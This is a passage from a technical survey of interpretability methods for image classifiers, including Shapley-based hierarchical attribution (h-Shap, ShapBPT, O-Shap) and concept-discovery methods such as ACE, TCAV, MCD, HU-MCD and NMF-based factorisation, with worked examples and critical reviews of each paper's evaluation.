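Because of step 4, h-Shap considers only the empty Q for each region. Reaching one 14-by-14-pixel square takes four levels and 64 runs, compared with 510 runs for repeated halving. In general, h-Shap needs at most 16k log₄ n runs, where k is the number of relevant regions at the lowest level.

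The result equals the exact Shapley values if the output is 1 whenever at least one important pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. Some medical tasks follow a similar rule, such as labelling a blood smear "infected" if it contains at least one infected cell. The rule doesn't fit a classifier that responds only when several parts are visible together. If the output is 1 only when a zebra's head and stripes are both visible, and they lie in different quadrants, each of those quadrants gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in the first round. In the next round, h-Shap hides everything outside the head's quadrant, so all 16 scores are 0. The same happens with the stripes, and the search ends without finding anything.

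The assumption also fails once regions become smaller than the object. Teneggi and colleagues found that the maps for blood smears failed with squares of 5 by 5 pixels, because the classifier couldn't recognise a cell from such a small piece. They suggest trying several minimum sizes. Objects that straddle two quadrants also cause problems, which they propose to reduce by shifting the grid and averaging the results.

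h-Shap was tested on artificial images containing crosses, blood smears with malaria parasites, and street scenes with green traffic lights. In all three cases it located the object more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods, including the Partition Explainer, and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but it was less accurate. These tasks favour h-Shap because a single cross, infected cell or green light is enough to give the image its label.

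### A tree that follows colour

ShapBPT keeps the Owen value but replaces the rectangles with a *binary partition tree*, a structure that engineers originally developed for representing images at several scales. The algorithm builds the tree from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as a region, and the two most similar neighbouring regions merge until one region covers the whole image. Reversing the merges then gives the order of the splits. The distance between two neighbouring regions is

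$$\mathrm{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\mathrm{clr}^2(T_i,T_j)\cdot\mathrm{area}(T_i,T_j)\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{pr}(T_i,T_j)}$$

All three terms describe the region that the merge would create. The term clr² is the squared difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel, summed over the channels. The other two are the region's area and perimeter.

For example, a grey region of 4 by 10 pixels with brightness from 200 to 210 has a neighbour on each side. One is a region of 6 by 10 pixels with brightness from 205 to 215. Merging with it would create a square of 100 pixels with a perimeter of 40 and a brightness range of 15. For a single channel, the distance is 15² × 100 × √40, or about 142,000. The other neighbour is a strip of 1 by 10 pixels with brightness from 100 to 110. Merging with it would create a smaller region, of 50 pixels with a perimeter of 30, but the brightness range would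 be 110 and the distance about 3.3 million. The algorithm therefore merges the two light regions first.

Rashid and colleagues report that they couldn't drop the area term because it keeps the tree roughly balanced. They tested removing the other terms on 100 photographs with a budget of 100 runs. Removing colour reduced the best overlap between the explanation and the object's outline by 24%, and removing the perimeter reduced it by 4%. High-contrast stripes remain a problem, as they are for SLIC, because a black stripe and a white one merge late.

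Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments, of which four used ImageNet-S50, a 50-class subset of the outlined photographs in ImageNet-S:

| Task | Images | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | ResNet50, a CNN |
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | Artificial linear model |
| ImageNet-S50 | 621 | SwinViT, a transformer |
| Object detection in everyday scenes | 274 | Yolo11s |
| Brown hair and glasses in portraits | 400 | CNN |
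| Defects in hazelnuts | 280 | VAE-GAN, a generative model |
| ImageNet-S50 | 593 | ViT-Base16, a transformer |

The ShapBPT paper compares its method with the Partition Explainer, LIME and several gradient-based methods, using insertion and deletion scores and the overlap with the correct outlines. ShapBPT had the best results overall, and with 100 runs it already beat most of the alternatives. The improvement was clearest for SwinViT, where ShapBPT scored best on every measure while the other methods spread much of the attribution over the background. For ResNet50, the Partition Explainer had a slightly better insertion score than ShapBPT but a worse deletion score, and Grad-CAM's overlap was close to ShapBPT's.

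The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which had one region for every five runs, or 200 regions at the largest budget of 1,000 runs. By the earlier noise estimate, 1,000 runs are enough for only 15 to 50 regions, so many of LIME's small attributions were probably random error.

In a separate study, 20 graduate students with some background in machine learning ranked four explanations for each of four photographs from most to least helpful. Each of the three masking methods was limited to 1,000 runs.

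| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the Partition Explainer was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not. The students said they liked its crisp, clean maps, but they had no way of telling whether a map was faithful. The study also used only four photographs, and Rashid and colleagues call it small and preliminary.

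### Colour borders and object outlines

As with XRAI, a close match with an object's outline doesn't show what the classifier used. The overlap measure also favours colour trees. Objects usually differ in colour from their surroundings, so regions that follow colour borders tend to fit the outlines whatever the classifier does.

Rashid and colleagues accept that a model may not use exactly the outlined area, but argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, since all methods face the same conditions. Identical conditions can still favour a method whose regions happen to have the right shape.

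Their better reply is the experiment with the artificial model, which outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the object's outline is the correct explanation by definition. ShapBPT scored better than halving at the same budget, and when they varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 runs, halving needed a much larger one to match it. This is good evidence that a colour tree finds the answer in fewer runs when the pixels that matter fill an object's outline, but that is also the best case for such a tree. An artificial model that counted the visible pixels in an arbitrary square would be a harder test, and halving could well score better on it.

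The insertion and deletion scores are more relevant to the objection because they don't use outlines. On these scores, ShapBPT has a strong result for SwinViT and a mixed one for ResNet50. Its advantage therefore can't come only from matching outlines, although the overlap results probably overstate its size.

Segment Anything produces overlapping regions, which don't form the strict hierarchy that the Owen value requires. Rashid and colleagues propose, as future work, painting the regions' outlines onto the image from largest to smallest and then merging neighbours into a tree.

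### Trees built from the network's scores

*Agglomerative contextual decomposition* (ACD), which Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) introduced in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, uses the network itself to decide what to merge. It first scores groups of pixels without masking the rest of the image. To do this, it divides each activation at every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that comes from everything else.

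This division is straightforward for layers that only multiply and add, apart from a constant term, which the method splits in proportion to the size of the two parts. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs a special rule. The new β is the old β with negative values set to zero, and the new γ is the layer's true output minus the new β. If β is 3 and γ is −5, the total is −2 and the layer outputs 0. The rule gives β = 3 and γ = −3, so the group keeps its credit even though the rest of the image has cancelled its effect. The group's score for a class is its β at the last layer, before the network scales its scores to lie between 0 and 1. Each such calculation takes about as much computation as running the classifier once.

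ACD then builds the tree in these steps:

1. Score every pixel or small block separately.
2. Add the highest-scoring groups to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring pixel or block, in every possible way.
4. Rank the extended groups by how much the score rises compared with the original group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then merge the remaining groups one by one.

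The rise in step 4 includes the neighbour's own contribution, so two strong neighbours can merge even if they don't interact. A block that matters only in combination with a distant one may score low at first and join late.

Singh and colleagues applied ACD to a photograph of a hockey player that VGG-16 classified as "puck". In the resulting tree, the score for "puck" stood out from the other likely classes only after a patch on the puck merged with one on the player's skates. This suggests that the network had learned to use skates as evidence for pucks. A single map with high values on both patches would show that the skates matter, but not that the score stands out only once the two patches are combined.

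They also tested how stable the trees are on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered 100 images with each of five *adversarial attacks*, which make small changes designed to fool a classifier, and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. The correlation between the two orders was 0.59 to 0.76 for ACD but only 0.13 to 0.26 when they built the trees with masking scores instead, so the scoring method matters at least as much as the merging procedure.

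Eleven graduate students then used explanations of two networks' decisions to guess which network was more accurate. On ImageNet, ACD was the only method that did better than chance, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15). One drawback of ACD is that it requires access to the network's internals and a rule for every type of layer.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, February 2026) combines the Owen value with a tree that depends on the classifier's output. It first uses an edge detector to find small closed regions. It then runs the classifier with only one region visible at a time and merges neighbours that get similar scores. It repeats this until it reaches the whole image, usually after four or five levels.

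They want the tree to satisfy a consistency condition between levels, the *positive T-property*. If the classifier assigns a region to a class, it must assign every larger region containing that region to the same class. For example, if a dog's face alone gets the label "dog", the face and body together must get it too. Zhou and colleagues show that rectangles don't guarantee this, since a larger rectangle can include background that changes the label.

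The proof that O-Shap does guarantee this condition is unconvincing because it treats the score of a merged region as the average of its parts' scores. Real classifiers don't behave this way. In the zebra example, the head alone scores 0.30 and the stripes alone score 0.50, but together they score 0.90 rather than the average of 0.40. A merge can also lower the score, even when the separate parts have similar scores. In the ladybug photograph described earlier, a few more visible pixels changed the label, which the condition forbids.

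Similar scores can also be a poor reason to merge. If a classifier needs the head, stripes and legs together, each alone scores 0, the same as a patch of sky. O-Shap can then use only the initial edges to separate the animal's parts from the background.

The paper's formulas also mistakenly put the binomial coefficient of the Shapley weight in the numerator instead of the denominator. With three regions, the weights then add up to 2 instead of 1. The formulas for the Owen value repeat the error. It is probably just an inverse missing from the typesetting, but implementing the formulas as printed would give attributions with the wrong total.

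The main test used a ResNet50 and photographs from ImageNet-S50. "SHAP" here means a version without a tree, and higher is better except for time:

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with object outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Attribution that falls on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

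O-Shap clearly leads in overlap with the object's outline and barely leads in the share of attribution on the object, but it scores lowest of the three on the bounding box, the rectangle around the object. The low scores for h-Shap are consistent with its limits, since one part is often not enough to recognise an ordinary photograph.

All three quality measures compare the explanation with the object's position, so the objection to ShapBPT's overlap results applies here too. Zhou and colleagues list a masking-based measure among their methods but omit it from the results table. They compare O-Shap's tree with rectangles and with SLIC only through example heat maps, and don't compare it with ShapBPT. Whether merging by the classifier's scores produces a more faithful explanation than merging by colour is therefore still untested.

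## Clustering regions from many images into concepts

LIME produces a separate map for each photograph, so fifty zebra photographs give fifty maps. Region 12 might have the highest attribution in one photograph and region 31 in the next, and someone has to look at both to see that they are striped. To conclude that striped texture matters for zebras in general, an analyst has to match regions across photographs and then score each set of matching regions as one unit. Concept methods match regions by the classifier's activations rather than by colour.

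### ACE: clustering segments from one class

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the starting point for most later work. They applied it to Inception-V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, one class at a time:

1. Take 50 training images of the class.
2. Divide each image three times with SLIC, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures.
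3. Resize every segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and fill the empty space with grey.
4. Run each resized segment through the network and record its activations at a late layer.
5. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means.
6. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
7. Score each remaining cluster with TCAV.

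The three segmentations produce 145 segments per image, or 7,250 per class. At most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them remain after step 6, so ACE discards at least 86%. The filter is meant to remove accidental clusters, such as near-identical grass patches from one photograph, but it can also remove a rare shortcut. A cluster that comes from a quarter of the images or fewer is kept only if it has more than 100 segments, so a watermark on five of the fifty photographs would probably be lost.

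### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) for concepts that a person defines with example images, such as thirty photographs of striped things. ACE, a later method, uses its clusters as the examples.

The method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the examples from those of random images. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two, pointing towards the examples. For an image x, let f(x) be the layer's activations and h the class score computed from them. The sensitivity to the concept is then a directional derivative, which measures how fast the class score changes as the activations move towards the concept:

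$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8):

| Zebra image | Gradient of the class score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the first sensitivity were 0.02 instead of 2.0. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and mention that another measure could take their sizes into account.

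The TCAV score doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the output, and this problem is worst in layers near the output. If only linear steps follow the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A concept that dominates the decision and one that barely affects it can then both score 1.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. With that many runs, even a small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

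The vector also reflects whatever the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. Similarly, a cluster of striped patches that all include some grass could produce a vector that partly represents grass.

TCAV describes a class, so it can't show whether a concept mattered in a particular photograph. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) combines it with LIME to show this. The method, CAVLI, finds the superpixels most closely associated with a concept and those with the most influence on the decision, and measures how much the two sets overlap. It could show, for instance, that the evidence for "cow" lies mostly on grassland. But the overlap, like LIME's attributions, depends on where the superpixel borders fall.

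### What ACE found in ImageNet

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked, so the network had learned a real pattern in the dataset. For "police van", the lettering on the vehicle was important and the asphalt was not.

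Thirty participants tried to spot the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled collection. With 15 questions of each type, the difference is 0.3 questions per person. ACE had also already removed outlying segments from its concepts. In another test, participants described a concept's segments in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym, so people agreed more on which segments belong together than on what to call them.

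To test importance, Ghorbani and colleagues assigned the segments of 1,000 validation images to the nearest concepts. Revealing only the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Hiding them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. These results are hard to judge without knowing how much of each image the five concepts covered, since they could cover most of the object.

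They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Chance is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, although the paper prints 0.001%. The network classified patches of zebra skin as "zebra" without the outline of an animal. This is strong evidence that the arrangement of parts matters little for some classes, though a segment from the coarsest division can contain much of an object.

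ACE sometimes produced apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network treats these surfaces differently or whether the three clusters should be merged.

### Grouping pixels by their effect on the output

SLIC draws ACE's segments without using the classifier, so no cluster can separate evidence that SLIC has already merged with something else. Ferragina and Nisticò (2024), in *A Clustering-based Approach for Interpreting Black-box Models*, avoid this by grouping pixels according to the classifier's response. Their method, CLAIM, works on one image at a time:

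1. Change one pixel by several fixed amounts, both up and down, and record how much the output changes each time.
2. Repeat this for every pixel, so that each has a list of changes.
3. Cluster the lists with k-means.
4. Use the length of each cluster's centre, as a vector, as the importance of its pixels.

In one experiment, a logistic regression, a simple linear model, learned to tell handwritten 3s from 9s after a rectangle was added to the corner of every training image of a 3. The model then gave an ordinary 3 a 97% probability of being a 9, because the rectangle was missing. CLAIM highlighted the empty corner. LIME's segmentation is unlikely to isolate that corner, because the rectangle isn't in the image.

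A harder version used a chequered patch in each of two corners, and CLAIM put both patches in one group. CLAIM scored 1.0 on both precision (the share of highlighted pixels that matter to the model) and recall (the share of these important pixels that are highlighted). LIME's top region had a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.82.

However, the test is close to circular. In a logistic regression, once the image is fixed, the effect of changing one pixel by a given amount depends only on that pixel's weight. CLAIM therefore groups the pixels by weight, and Ferragina and Nisticò use the same weights to decide which pixels matter. In a neural network that responds to combinations of pixels, changing any single pixel of the zebra behind a tree trunk has almost no effect, so CLAIM would have nothing to group.

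The number of runs also rises quickly with image size. Changing each pixel twice takes 1,568 runs for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, but more than 100,000 for a standard photograph, even if each change alters all three colours together.

### Clustering activations without segments

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, also object to ACE's resizing, because stretched and padded segments are unlike the training images, lose all information about scale and may have distorted proportions. An enlarged piece of a zebra's leg could resemble a road crossing. Ghorbani and colleagues present one effect of resizing as a strength, since it let ACE group a car window with another twice its size in the same concept.

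Clustering complete images avoids the need to cut out segments. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (Liu and Arık, 2020) does this at four layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 15 clusters per layer. A surrogate model predicts an image's class from the mix of labels among the training images that share its cluster at each layer, averaged over the layers. It matched the network's prediction on 92.3% of test images, but on only 61% for another network trained on 20 broad categories of the more varied CIFAR-100.

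In the early layers, images in the same cluster mostly shared a colour scheme, so a cat and a frog could end up together. Clusters in the last layer divided the classes more finely, for example into horses whose bodies face the same way. But when a cluster consists of complete zebra photographs, we can't tell from it whether the stripes or the grass brought them together.

Another option is to cluster the channels. Lambert, Soni and colleagues (*Clustering for Explainability*, 2024) used a version of ResNet-50 whose last layer produces 2,048 channel maps of 8 by 8 values for each image. They grouped maps with similar patterns, set all the channels in one group to zero, and recorded how the class probability changed. Unlike TCAV, this measures the size of an effect. However, they clustered each image separately, so the groups don't carry over to other photographs. Setting channels to zero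 also puts the network in an unfamiliar state.

### Splitting one patch among several concepts

K-means assigns each item to one cluster, so a patch that shows a striped leg in tall grass has to count as either stripes or grass. MCD, short for multi-dimensional concept discovery, lets one patch contain several concepts. It does the following:

1. Run complete images through the network and collect the activations at each position of the last convolutional layer, as one vector per position.
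2. Write each vector as a weighted sum of as few other vectors as possible, and cluster together the vectors that help to build each other.
3. Find the main directions in which the vectors of each cluster vary.
4. Split any new vector into one piece per concept, plus a remainder that no concept covers.

Step 2 is *sparse subspace clustering*. A subspace contains everything that can be built from a few directions, like a plane through the origin. A faint and a strong response to stripes can be far apart in activation space and still lie in the same subspace, so this method can group them where k-means might not. Each vector belongs to one cluster at this stage, and mixtures appear in step 4. Matrix factorisation allows mixtures while it is finding the concepts.

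In the networks that Vielhaben and colleagues used, only averaging and a linear formula follow the last convolutional layer. The class score before scaling, called the logit, is therefore the product of the average activation vector φ and the class's weights w, plus a constant. If φ^l is the piece of φ that belongs to concept l, then

$$\varphi\cdot w=\sum_{l}\varphi^{l}\cdot w$$

Each term is the attribution of one concept in one image, including its size, and the terms and the constant add up to the logit.

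For example, in a layer with three channels, stripes might point along (1, 0, 0), grass along (1, 1, 0) and the remainder along (0, 0, 1). An image with φ = (3, 1, 2) then contains two units of stripes, one of grass and two of the remainder. If w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), the stripes add 1.0 to the logit, the grass adds 0.2 and the remainder adds 0.2, for a total of 1.4.

If the clustering had instead found that grass points along (0, 1, 0), the same image would contain three units of stripes, which add 1.5, and one unit of grass, which subtracts 0.3. The total would still be 1.4, but grass would count against the class instead of for it. Contributions can therefore add up correctly even when the concepts are wrong, and a small error in one concept can change the attribution of another.

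Perpendicular concepts would remove this dependence, but Vielhaben and colleagues found that they work poorly. In ten ImageNet classes, one perpendicular concept tended to cover the whole object while the others contributed almost nothing. In a photograph of a golden retriever, the unrestricted version separated the head from the fur, but the perpendicular versions didn't.

MCD and ACE were compared by hiding each method's concepts in order of importance and measuring the classifier's accuracy. Because segment sizes differ between methods, accuracy was plotted against the share of the image that was hidden. It fell faster with MCD's concepts than with ACE's. The steepest fall is not enough to identify the better method, since a method could achieve it by putting the entire object into one concept.

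### How many concepts to look for

ACE's choice of 25 clusters is arbitrary. MCD instead adds concepts until they cover a chosen share of the class's weights. If w⊥ is the part of w that lies outside all the concepts, the completeness score is

$$\eta=1-\frac{\lVert w^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

In the three-channel example, w⊥ is (0, 0, 0.1), so η = 1 − 0.01/0.35 = 0.97. The table shows how many concepts Vielhaben and colleagues needed to reach η = 0.5 for a ResNet-50, averaged over the ten classes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds single perpendicular directions.

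| Clustering method | Concepts | Directions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 |

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is about 30 times more concise than PCA, which is true of the number of concepts. But MCD's 4.8 concepts have 44.2 directions each, or roughly 210 in total, which is more than PCA uses. MCD needs fewer concepts because each one contains many directions, and this helps only if people can recognise each concept as one thing.

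The completeness target of 0.5 is also a choice, and the number of concepts needed to reach it depends heavily on the network. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 for a ResNet-50 with its original training but 0.49 for the same architecture with newer training.

Measures of cluster quality don't settle the question either. Lambert and colleagues used the silhouette score, which is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Going from three to nine clusters lowered the score when they grouped channels by their full pattern, but raised it when they grouped channels only by the position of their strongest response. An 8 by 8 map has only 64 positions, so 64 clusters based on position could all be perfectly tight even if they meant nothing.

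### Concepts that people can tell apart

MCD's concept maps have the coarse grid of the last layer, so they look blocky when enlarged. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to segments but takes them from Segment Anything, using 400 images per class. Its method, HU-MCD, clusters the segments' activations with sparse subspace clustering and then calculates attributions as MCD does.

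HU-MCD uses *layer masking* instead of resizing the segments. It passes the mask through the network along with the image and discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels. The first layer still processes the complete image, so a narrow band around the segment remains visible. Without this band, the padding at the border could erase the shape of a small object such as a tyre.

To measure whether people understand the concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 online participants an image with one region highlighted, along with examples of five concepts from the same class. Participants chose which concept the region belonged to and marked which of the five they recognised. The last column counts a recognised concept only if the participant gave it a unique description.

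| Method | Correct concept | Recognisable | Recognisable and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

MCD came last at matching, even though participants recognised about half of its concepts, because many concepts within a class looked alike. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below that. ACE scored 43% at matching, far below its 99% in the odd-one-out test, but finding the odd one out mainly requires a concept's examples to resemble each other, while matching also requires the concepts within a class to look different.

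On 500 validation images, HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD when the most important concepts were hidden first. When concepts were revealed from a fully masked image, its lead over MCD shrank and ACE did little better than chance, but in the original experiment ACE's top five concepts had restored 80% of the accuracy. The two tests used different networks and rules for choosing the concepts, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

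The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* compares layer masking with ACE's resizing and with a grey fill that leaves each segment at its original size. Layer masking gave the best results, and the other two were about equal. Grobrügge and colleagues take the near tie as evidence that scale matters, because resizing leaves less grey around a small segment and should otherwise have helped. That is plausible, but the results could also have been close because neither scale nor the amount of grey mattered much. The experiment therefore supports layer masking more strongly than it supports any particular explanation of why resizing does harm.

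HU-MCD sets the number of clusters for each class to the average number of segments per image, which ranges from 11 for "airliner" to 20 for "police van". This avoids using one fixed number for all classes, but the number reflects how cluttered the photographs are rather than how many concepts the classifier uses. Completeness was between 0.65 and 0.79.

One concept for "tailed frog" showed human hands, a likely shortcut. Shortcuts that don't form an object are harder to find this way. *ConceptScope* (2025) argues that HU-MCD finds coarse units such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. As an alternative, it proposes sparse autoencoders, which learn a much larger set of directions. HU-MCD does score every concept against the class's weights, so the paper's claim that it has no formal way to relate a concept to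 a class is too strong.

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, a set of slides with preliminary results, Puścian (2026) applied MCD to SigLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and captions into comparable vectors. Puścian looked for six concepts in image patches and, separately, in the words of captions. Across matching images and captions, the strengths of the image and text concepts correlated at 0.86 for clothing, 0.36 for people and −0.47 for vehicles.

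In one photograph of a cyclist, the strongest evidence for "vehicle" covered the rider's body rather than the bicycle, which may be due to how the patches were labelled. Puścian trained a separate linear classifier on SigLIP's activations and labelled every patch that touched the vehicle's bounding box as part of the vehicle, and a box around a bicycle usually includes some of the rider.

Removing concepts one at a time showed that one concept dominated for each type of object. The slides treat the concepts as perpendicular. Vielhaben and colleagues found that perpendicular concepts collapsed into one broad concept, and the same could have happened here.

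## Splitting activations into overlapping concepts

Matrix factorisation describes the activations of an image patch as a sum of concepts. Unlike MCD, it finds the concepts and their amounts together, without clustering the patches first, and each concept is usually a single direction.

Suppose a layer has three channels, the direction for stripes is (1, 0, 2) and the direction for grass is (0, 3, 1). A patch with one unit of each has activations (1, 3, 3). If the two k-means centres are at those same points, the squared distance from the patch is 10 to stripes and 5 to grass. K-means therefore assigns the patch to grass and does not record the stripes, while factorisation finds one unit of each.

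If the next step is a linear output layer with weights (0.5, −0.1, 1.0), the patch scores 3.2, which is exactly the sum of the contributions from stripes (0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5) and grass (−0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7). K-means replaces the patch with the grass centre, which scores only 0.7, so an explanation based on it leaves out the 2.5 from stripes.

### One problem with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the common ways of finding concepts all solve the same problem. Let A be a table of activations with one row per image or patch. The task is to find two smaller tables, U and W, that come as close as possible to reproducing it:

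$$A\approx UW^{\mathsf T},\qquad \min_{U,W}\ \lVert A-UW^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F^2$$

The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one patch contains. W is called the dictionary. The methods differ only in what they allow U and W to be:

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| k-means, as in ACE | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 |
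| PCA | The directions in W are perpendicular |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and W contain no negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U, and each row has few non-zero entries |

PCA has the smallest possible error for a given number of directions, but its directions must be perpendicular, which often makes them hard to interpret. Stripes and grass both activate the third channel, so they aren't perpendicular. If the first direction were stripes, the second would have to be roughly (−0.4, 3, 0.2). The mixed patch would then contain 1.4 units of stripes, which add 3.5 to the score, and one unit of the second direction, which subtracts 0.3. The total is still 3.2, but a patch of pure grass would contain 0.4 units of stripes. PCA's directions also follow the greatest variation, so they can miss a dog's head that appears in every photograph of the class.

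NMF only adds concepts together, so one can't cancel another. This tends to produce parts, such as a head and legs, rather than contrasts between whole images. Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for the last layer of a ResNet50. Instability is how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the data.

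| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in U | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

They prefer NMF as a compromise, which seems fair because it reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA and is far more stable. But an error of 0.57 is large for any method meant to describe what a layer computes, and the table doesn't show whether the part that isn't reconstructed affects the classifier's decision.

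### From heat maps to an exact split of the score

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied NMF to the activations of a trained network, which they believed no one had done before. Many CNNs pass their activations through ReLU, so the activations are already non-negative, as NMF requires. The method treats every position in every image as a separate row of A. After the factorisation, it puts each concept's amounts back in their grid positions, which gives one heat map per concept for each image.

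Collins and colleagues increased the number of concepts from one to four on a set of photographs of a gymnast. With one concept, the method highlighted most of her body. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs, and with three, it also separated her arms from her legs. The fourth concept picked out the beam. The method also found matching parts in five photographs of the Taj Mahal, although the network had no class for it.

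The maps are coarse because deep layers have few positions. With a single concept, their overlap with the outline of the whole object was 41% to 65% on five sets of photographs, and a refinement step raised this to 51% to 76%. On the gymnast, an earlier method designed to outline objects reached 94%, compared with 52% for the refined maps. The bigger limitation for explanation is that the method never uses the class score, so a heat map can show that the network responds consistently to the beam, but not whether the beam affects the answer.

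Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, added the missing link. Their method, ICE, factorises the last block of activations in a CNN where only averaging over positions and a linear layer follow. If q holds the weights for one class, the class score is

$$\text{score}=b+\sum_j \bar u_j\,(w_j\cdot q)+\bar r\cdot q$$

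Here ū_j is the average amount of concept j over all positions, w_j is its direction, r̄ is the average of what the dictionary fails to reproduce, and b is a constant. For example, if one of an image's four positions shows only stripes, two show only grass and one shows both, the average amounts are 0.5 for stripes and 0.75 for grass. Stripes therefore contribute 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 and grass contributes 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525.

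As in MCD, the last term absorbs the errors, so the terms add up even if the concepts are poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how well the concepts work without the last term. They built dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and replaced the activations with their reconstructions. PCA preserved the network's predictions best. NMF came close with few concepts but fell further behind as the number grew, and k-means was worst. The paper's abstract credits NMF with superior fidelity, but it was superior only to k-means.

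Replacing the classifier with its NMF or PCA reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% when there were 30 or more concepts. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting this loss where explanations have to be accurate, because the explanation would describe the deployed model exactly. The test was lenient, since each image had only five candidate classes.

### How CRAFT works

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, combined NMF with a different way of cutting up images and a different measure of importance. CRAFT explains a class as follows:

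1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random rectangular crops from them and enlarge each crop to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through the network and average a late layer's activations over all positions, so that each crop becomes one row of A.
4. Factorise A with NMF.
5. Score the importance of each concept by varying its amount and recording how much the class score changes.
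6. If a concept is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.
7. For a single image, draw a map that shows where each concept appears.

Crops avoid the grey filling that ACE puts around its segments, and many networks were trained on crops. But a rectangle around a striped leg always includes some grass, and enlarging the crop changes its scale, which was one of the objections to ACE.

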